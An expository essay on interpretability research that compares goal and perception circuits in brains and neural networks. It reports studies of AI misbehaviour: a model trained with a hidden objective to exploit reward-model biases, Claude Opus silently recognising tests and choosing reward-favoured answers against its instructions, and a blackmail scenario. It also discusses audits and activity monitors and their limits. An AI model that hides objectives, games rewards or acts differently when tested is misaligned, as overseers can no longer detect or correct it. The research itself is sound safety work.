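An oracle's question can give away a plausible answer. Asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian, an oracle might say yes because the question mentions it. The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed avoids this by describing activity without a question. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, turns a single list of activity values $\mathbf{h}$ into a few paragraphs of text $z$. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activity. Training reduces the average error

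$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many examples. The idea is that a text from which the activity can be recovered must contain much of the activity's information.

Starting from unmodified copies produced nonsense, so the team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. After this training, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activity, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60 to 80%.

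The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a code in which "mouse" means that the text is in French. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the text seems to carry its information mostly through its ordinary meaning.

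The descriptions still contain many false statements, and further training didn't make these rarer. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle that the text didn't name. Broad themes are more reliable than details. A claim is also more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true.

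Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried the method on the Haiku model with the hidden objective (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). An automated auditor using the method, without access to the model's training data, found the objective in 12 to 15% of attempts. Without the method, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the method's descriptions of the model's activity and found the phrase "known reward model biases".

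This is an advance on searching the training data, but two details of the experiment helped the auditor. First, the researchers chose the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already found the relevant features. Verbalisers trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models, and an auditor facing an unknown objective wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the verbaliser started as a copy of the model being audited, so it had also learned about the fictional study. Some of its descriptions may have come partly from its own memory, which could still help an auditor but makes them weaker evidence of what was active at that moment.

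An auditor that succeeds in about one attempt in seven also needs a way to recognise which attempts succeeded.

### Checking a description when nobody knows the goal

Researchers can test an interpretability tool by planting a secret in a model and measuring how well the tool uncovers it, but a goal that emerges in ordinary training may look different inside the network. In a model with no planted secret, researchers can still change something that should affect the hidden state and check whether the tool's descriptions change with it.

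Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6. They described the model's activity at 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Opus recognised a test of destructive coding in 16% of transcripts, though it never said so. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and less than 1% in ordinary use by consenting users.

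The comparison with ordinary use is essential, because looking at 50 tokens gives a tool 50 chances of a false alarm. If each description had a probability $p$ of wrongly mentioning a test, independently of the others, the share of transcripts counted by mistake would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}.$$

Even when $p$ is 0.1%, this is 4.9%. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts of programming work at Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing tests.

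This comparison can't rule out that a verbaliser might recognise a famous set of programming problems and write "test" even if the original model had represented only the programming. Steering gives a better check because it changes the activity without changing the prompt. When the researchers pushed the activity towards test recognition, the descriptions mentioned tests more often in all six sets of tests they tried, and pushing it the other way had the opposite effect. The measure also misses cases. In a scenario in which Opus could blackmail an engineer, its written output mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions did.

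Researchers can test a description by editing it and using the reconstructor to turn it back into activity. In the couplet about the carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in a description of the activity at the line break. They then reconstructed activity from both versions and added the difference to the model. This redirected the rhyme about half the time, sometimes with odd results.

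A second edit came closer to changing an objective. Opus had to name an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token and steered the model with the resulting difference in activity. Opus then chose odd numbers more often than it did before the edit or after a random change to its activity. This is good evidence that the descriptions had captured something that influenced the choice. But the edit probably changed which numbers the model took to be rewarded rather than its tendency to seek the reward, much as edits in the cheese maze changed the apparent location of the cheese.

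A description can also lead researchers to evidence outside the network. An early version of Opus sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it answered. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

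Researchers can check an interpretability tool by applying it to a system where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Several interpretability methods similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A fair control for a hidden-objective audit would be to give the same auditor a similar model without a hidden objective and count how often the auditor still reports one.

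### Why two research teams changed direction

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on them with experiments.

Nanda traces the change partly to his team's work on sparse autoencoders, which took up most of 2024. The team at first measured how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity in an interpretable form, and Nanda doubts that the first half of that year taught him much. The team learned more once it tried them on practical tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but linear probes and steering vectors did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

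In the audits by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, sparse autoencoders trained on general text didn't reliably help, although on this account they should suit hidden objectives because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. The autoencoders had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. An autoencoder may not learn a feature for an idea that is rare in its training data, even if the idea is important to the model.

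The Sonnet case was another influence. Nanda points out that subtracting one simple difference in activity contributed to it, while years of work towards a near-complete understanding of networks did not. He also argues that recent models are capable enough for researchers to study problems such as test recognition directly. His team still follows its curiosity, but aims to check after about two weeks whether a project has found something true and useful.

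*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had long aimed to explain networks fully by their parts, which proved difficult. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's main reason is that reading what a model writes may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without written reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Investigations of real incidents, such as attacks by Claude models on outside computer systems, also often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activity into text, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

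### The case for continuing towards mechanisms

Tools that describe a model's activity in words do little to show how it reaches a decision. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle's answers don't reveal any mechanism, so researchers can't use them to build up an account of how the model works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that some information may be impossible to put into words. For instance, a model might be unable to name the secret phrase that triggers a planted behaviour, even if a mechanistic method could detect it.

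In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025), researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. An oracle might have reported that the model was withholding the answer, but the researchers identified the mechanism, in which features for harm and refusal together reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

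Some newer tools keep more of this transparency. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (October 2026) describes an improved version of the method that found the unwritten word "spider" in Claude's activity. The improved version uses one fixed linear calculation per layer, so it has less room to introduce made-up details than a verbaliser that writes paragraphs.

Nick Cammarata, who sorted the photographs in the study of curve detectors, makes the most optimistic argument. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early because they blamed superposition for problems with other causes. He attributes the apparent incoherence of InceptionV1's last layers to the network's design and weak tools. He finds that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data.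 He also thinks researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could study a network's own neurons without first training an autoencoder to separate them, which would remove one source of missing features. But his clearest result concerns an image classifier, which has no objective to hide. In a language model, even a perfectly readable neuron for reward-model bias could represent either a topic or a goal, and researchers would have to trace its effects to find out which.

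## Explanations for the difference, tested against the cases

Across the eight cases, whether a case involves perception or planning doesn't fully determine how well researchers understand it. The table gives a rough rating of each case on the four tests.

| Case | Decoding | Intervention | Mechanism | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors | yes | partly | yes | good for shapes, weaker for photographs |
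| Fly steering circuit | yes | yes | mostly | yes, but the effects are small |
| Sokoban network | yes | yes | mostly | fairly good |
| Primary visual cortex | yes | little tested | partly | neurons' responses, not behaviour |
| Word planning in language models | in some models | in some models | partly | weak |
| Prefrontal cortex | yes | mostly lesions | contested | little |
| Coin and cheese agents | objects, not goals | partly | no | from training, not from circuits |
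| Hidden objectives | sometimes | weak | no | from training, not from circuits |

Researchers have succeeded at decoding and intervention in the chess network Leela, but they have not explained the mechanism. Any explanation of why goals are hard to interpret also has to fit the fly and the Sokoban network. Both steer towards a goal and use feedback, yet researchers traced their circuits nearly as well as the curve detectors.

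### Setting a stimulus and setting a goal

Hubel and Wiesel could set a bar of light to any angle, but an experimenter can't control an animal's goal in the same way. If this is the main obstacle, researchers should be able to interpret goal circuits well whenever they find a way to set the goal.

In the fly, heading and goal can be compared within one circuit. Researchers could change a fly's apparent heading at any moment, but each fly chose its own goals, usually only a few during an experiment. Mussells Pires and colleagues therefore had to pool cells from many flies to work out how a steering cell's response depends on the goal. Stimulating the goal cells with a laser gave them only partial control. They could predict the angle between the directions for two laser spots, but not either direction alone, because the internal compass has a different offset from the bar in each fly. They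 gained full control only when they used wind to teach each fly a direction.

Researchers can also set the goal in Sokoban, by placing the targets on the board, and in a couplet, by choosing the last word of the first line. Being able to set the goal seems to help, but it isn't enough. Mante and colleagues used a cue to tell monkeys whether to report motion or colour, and the mechanism remained ambiguous. In the coin game, researchers could put the coin anywhere, but the coin turned out not to be the goal. Lack of control better explains why goals are hard to find and verify than why they are hard to explain once found.

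### Distance, time and feedback

An edge detector is only a few connections from the eye. If distance from the input makes a variable hard to interpret, understanding should decline with depth in vision as well as in planning, and it often does. Models of the visual system got worse from the retina to V4, and Olah's team understood far fewer of InceptionV1's later neurons than of its early ones.

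The Sokoban network fits less well. It runs nine layers of computation per move, so by the tenth move its activity can depend on 90 layers, yet its plans are still readable. One reason may be that every layer also receives the image directly, which gives plans a much shorter route from the input. Taufeeque and colleagues combined the weights between the image and a path channel into a single nine-by-nine grid that showed how boxes and targets start a path.

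Distance from behaviour probably matters too. The fly's goal cells are only two connections away from neurons that carry commands out of the brain, so the goal signal is close to the fly's turning, which researchers can measure. But Leela's last layers are also close to its output, and nobody has described the circuit there that overrides good moves.

The cases count against another explanation, that planning is hard to interpret because it unfolds over time, with activity feeding back into the cells that produced it. If that were the reason, researchers should be able to trace circuits without feedback and struggle with the rest. Leela computes each move in a single pass without loops, yet its mechanism is still unknown. Researchers have traced circuits in the fly and the Sokoban network even though both involve feedback. The fly's compass depends on neurons that excite one another, its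 goal cells suppress one another more strongly the further apart they are, and every turn changes what the fly sees.

Feedback was manageable in the Sokoban network because the same weights apply at every step. Once Taufeeque and colleagues had worked out the rule that extends a path by one square, they knew the rule for every later step. They also traced how a stored plan moves from a long-term channel to a short-term one.

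Feedback is a bigger problem when researchers can record activity but can't see the connections. Researchers couldn't tell from recordings of the prefrontal cortex whether the context changed the recurrent connections or the inputs, but they could have checked if they had been able to read the weights.

### Mixed variables

Control systems may also be hard to interpret because their neurons mix more variables. If so, the units in the planners that researchers have traced should mix unusually few. The Sokoban network fits this prediction, since Taufeeque and colleagues could label 75 of its 96 channels, many of them with movement in a single direction.

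Each of the fly's steering cells mixes heading and goal nonlinearly, and the circuit couldn't steer otherwise. Mussells Pires and colleagues could still describe their average response with a short formula, because they knew which two variables to examine. So mixing is a serious obstacle mainly when a cell depends on many variables or on unknown ones.

Mixing occurs in perception too, as in the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that neuroscientists have studied how mixing makes a population of neurons more flexible, while interpretability researchers have mostly treated it as something to undo.

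The units that are easiest to interpret may also not be the ones that matter most to a network's performance. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, reviews studies in which the sharpness of single units' tuning mattered much less to performance than neuroscientists would have expected, and strong tuning sometimes went with worse performance. Researchers who start with the units that are easiest to label could therefore explain a less important part of the network well, which could make vision look better understood than it is.

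### Theories of the task

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry it out. He and his colleagues use a cash register as an example. The problem is addition, the procedure might be to add decimal digits from right to left and carry, and the parts might be gears or electronic circuits. Someone who already knows that the machine adds has far fewer procedures to consider.

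Researchers have a good candidate for the problem that early vision solves, which is to describe natural images accurately with little activity. If a lack of such theories holds back the study of control, the successes should come where a theory existed first. The fly fits this prediction very well. *Olfactory navigation in arthropods* lists six modelling studies in which the steering cells compare a goal with the current heading, and Mussells Pires and colleagues drew on such theories when deciding where to look for the goal. In Sokoban, the rules determine what counts as a good plan, and searching from both ends was already a standard technique.

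Engineers and psychologists have many theories of control, which describe how a system should reach a goal, but researchers lack a theory of which goal a system will acquire. Jensen and colleagues compared several theories of control in their simulated mazes. These theories generally take the goal as given. In the coin game's training levels, a perfect theory of how to get to the right-hand end would apply equally well to an agent pursuing the coin and one pursuing the wall.

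Vision researchers can also be wrong about what a network has learned to do. He and colleagues describe image classifiers that learned to recognise objects largely by their texture, whereas people rely more on shape. A researcher who assumed that such a network recognised shapes would look for the wrong procedure.

In both the fly and the Sokoban network, the researchers also knew the right answer in advance. They could see which way the fly kept walking, and they knew that boxes belong on targets. Lindsay warns that such knowledge can make a method look better than it is, because the researcher's expectations may lead to the answer. Lindsay proposes turning the explanation into a prediction and testing it with a new experiment. Both cases hold up fairly well by this standard. When researchers silenced steering cells, flies lost about as many directions as the model predicted, and the Sokoban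 network took a longer route when the researchers gave it a head start.

These experiments support the mechanisms, but they don't show that the same methods would have found an unknown goal. The audits for hidden objectives test this more directly, and automated auditors without access to the training data usually failed.

### Fodor's globality and the value of repetition

Fodor thought that planning is hard to explain scientifically because it can draw on anything the planner knows. If this is a matter of degree, the best-understood planners should be the ones that draw on the least information, and they are. The fly's steering cells compare two angles. The Sokoban network needs only the board. A distant wall can change a whole route, but its influence travels through activity that passes from square to square. Pinker argued that local steps of this kind can carry out a global process.

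The Sokoban network also allows a comparison of two behaviors within the same network. Researchers can explain how it finds a route for one box, which depends mainly on the squares along the way, but not when it leaves one box to move another, which may depend on the positions of all the boxes. The behavior that may depend on more factors is less well understood, as Fodor would expect.

Globality doesn't explain why the coin agent was hard to interpret. The agent was hard to interpret because two goals produced the same behaviour in training, not because it drew on too much information. Globality is also hard to separate from size, since a system that can use more information usually has more parts.

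The successful cases also contain a lot of repetition, which helps explain why they could be described briefly. The curve circuit repeats the same patterns at different angles, the fly's steering cells repeat one calculation for different directions, and the Sokoban network repeats its rules on every square. Repetition can greatly reduce the number of distinct neurons to study. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* compares human V1, which has about 150 million neurons, with the early layers of InceptionV1, which have only about 1,000 distinct ones.

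Repetition doesn't guarantee that researchers can interpret a network, since the cheese agent and Leela also reuse weights across positions. But without repetition, researchers have to explain each part separately. For example, a feature for the preferences of reward models has no obvious counterpart at another angle or on another square.

### Are the comparisons fair?

Planning circuits might be harder to interpret because the systems are larger or have harder tasks, rather than because they involve goals. In one comparison, the curve circuit has around 50,000 weights, while the whole Sokoban network has more than a million. Taufeeque and colleagues believe that their description of the Sokoban network is the most detailed so far of any network this complex. They note that the InceptionV1 team labelled features very thoroughly but explained the weights of only a small part of the network.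 Studies of language models deal with much larger networks, but mostly explain simpler algorithms, often for one prompt at a time. If researchers compared whole networks, they might find that the Sokoban network is better understood than vision networks.

Comparisons within one network are more informative because they hold size constant. In CoinRun, researchers could interpret the features for objects much more easily than the later layers that lead to an action. In Leela, the label for the opponent's knights fitted its feature much better than the label for a queen's checkmate threats did. The perception-like features were easier to interpret in both cases even though size did not differ, but the object features in CoinRun were also closer to the input.

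Researchers may also judge vision by a lower standard. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) distinguish semantic interpretation, which identifies what a network represents, from algorithmic interpretation, which identifies the operations it performs. Much of vision's reputation for being interpretable comes from semantic interpretation. If an edge detector counts as a success because its response matches a label, then a prefrontal neuron that fires before a leftward cursor movement at the third step should count too. Theories of V1 should also have to explain how an animal recognises what it sees if theories of planning have to explain its choices. The models described here predict V1's responses but are far from explaining recognition.

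A network can predict a system's behavior accurately without capturing how the system works. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes how Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to infer the forces between the bodies, those forces implied a nonsensical law of gravity that was different for each sample of data. The networks that predict V1's responses could have the same weakness.

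This double standard probably explains a good part of the contrast between the visual and prefrontal cortex. It can't explain the case of the curve detectors, where researchers rebuilt the circuit by hand, or the contrast between objects and goals in CoinRun.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

If poor access were the main problem, a system that researchers could record completely and alter at will should be easy to understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this on the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors. They simulated the chip as it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor without noise and disable any of them.

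Engineers understand this chip completely, as a hierarchy. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two stored numbers in a circuit called an adder. The adder consists of logic gates, and the gates consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the chip to see whether any would reveal this hierarchy.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
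|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | several "cell types" | all the transistors are physically alike |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,560 that every game needed and 186 that only one game needed | no transistor has the job of running a particular game |
| Measuring tuning | transistors that responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | the ones examined had no direct role in setting it |
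| Averaging activity by region | rhythms like those in brains | the rhythms were by-products of the computation |
| Testing which regions influence which | some real influences | others, including an obvious one |
| Summarising all activity in six patterns | the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | how the chip uses either to process information |

The results from disabling transistors are particularly easy to misread. An adder has to carry when it adds 1 and 1 in binary. Suppose a fault prevents the carry, and only Donkey Kong happens to add two 1s in that position as it starts. The fault would stop Donkey Kong but not the other games, so a researcher might conclude that this is the "Donkey Kong transistor". That label would be wrong as soon as another game needed the carry.

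The methods therefore did reasonably well at decoding and intervention but found almost nothing about the mechanism. Jonas and Kording suggest that they could have isolated one computation if they had been able to control exactly which code the chip was running, and that they could have searched for an adder if they had known the chip contained them. Researchers had both kinds of advantage with the fly and the Sokoban network, where they could set the goal and had a good idea of the computation they were looking for.

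Neuroscientists disagreed about how much the study shows about brains. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Anthony Zador largely accepts the study's criticism of current methods, while Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He points out that a computer's software is separate from its hardware, whereas learning changes the brain's circuits.

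Sejnowski's distinction matters for goals. Donkey Kong is a program in memory, so we shouldn't expect to find it in the chip's transistors, but the Sokoban network stores its tendency to move boxes onto targets in its weights. A language model gets some goals from training and others from the prompt, so a researcher who looked only at its weights could miss a goal that exists only for the length of a conversation.

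Benster objects in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that Jonas and Kording left out direct stimulation. They could have identified a logic gate by setting the inputs to a few transistors and measuring the output, then worked up to an adder. The objection is fair, and stimulation was essential in the fly. But Benster acknowledges that the method depends on knowing which parts form a module, which is often unclear in a brain.

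*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, is a more optimistic reply to *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* It argues that the same methods have revealed much more about brains than they did about the chip. Neuroscientists have found neurons that respond to a particular actress, erased specific memories in animals and decoded where an animal is about to go. The essay attributes the difference to how the systems came about. Engineers design each level of a computer separately and hide its workings from the other levels, so a transistor's activity has little to do with the game on the screen. Learning gradually adjusts a brain or an artificial network according to how well the whole performs, so its parts come to track things in the world.

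This would explain why so many units in trained networks have sensible labels. But the essay offers it as a guess, and most of its examples concern decoding and intervention, where the chip study also had some success. The essay also accepts that we have no explanation of brains or language models like the one we have for how turning a key starts an engine. The reply therefore gives better support for searching for representations than for expecting researchers to find mechanisms.

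Communications of the ACM quotes another defence, from Michael Lewicki, who works on neural processing. He argues that one group's failure doesn't mean that a whole field that has spent decades developing specialised tools and theories will fail too. He agrees that data alone won't be enough, and compares neuroscience to astronomy before Newton, when astronomers had plenty of measurements of the planets but couldn't explain their motion.

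### How far the analogy between brains and networks holds

The clearest difference is that researchers can read and change every part of an artificial network. Even a perfect wiring map of a brain might not show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* adds that many teams can study the same network, so once one team has labelled a neuron, all the others can use it. A neuroscientist soon loses access to a neuron and can't pass it on to a colleague.

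This access probably explains much of the gap between the Sokoban network and the prefrontal cortex. Researchers have proposed similar codes for both, but they could check the proposal against the weights only in the network.

Access to a system's internals isn't enough to explain it, as the microprocessor case showed. Lindsay sees a benefit in this, because researchers who can't explain an artificial network can't blame an unrecorded brain area or a noisy electrode, and have to consider whether their methods are at fault.

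Researchers also cannot try every intervention. The Transmitter's *Trading places* cites theoretical results in which the number of interventions needed to understand a network's circuits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A researcher could silence any of $2^{96}$ (about $8 \times 10^{28}$) subsets of the Sokoban network's 96 channels. This is a worst case, and Taufeeque and colleagues needed only a tiny fraction of these experiments because the labels suggested which ones to run. But according to the essay, an intervention can also lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network, so even a successful experiment may support a wrong label.

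Brains and artificial networks differ in ways that could make either one harder to interpret. He and colleagues note that a real neuron, unlike an artificial one, takes part in complicated chemistry, and that its role may change from one situation to another. But brains may learn by more local rules than the ones engineers use to train networks, which could make brain functions more separate and easier to assign to particular parts. The fact that a fly has dedicated cells for a goal is therefore weak evidence that a language model keeps its goals in one place.

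The methods may carry over to brains better than the findings. Lindsay argues that an artificial network can be a fair test of a method even if it works differently from a brain, provided it meets the method's assumptions. Neuroscientists already use the same method on two species without assuming that both solve a task the same way. If a method can't recover the plan in a Sokoban network, where researchers can check the answer against the weights, they have little reason to trust it on a monkey's brain.
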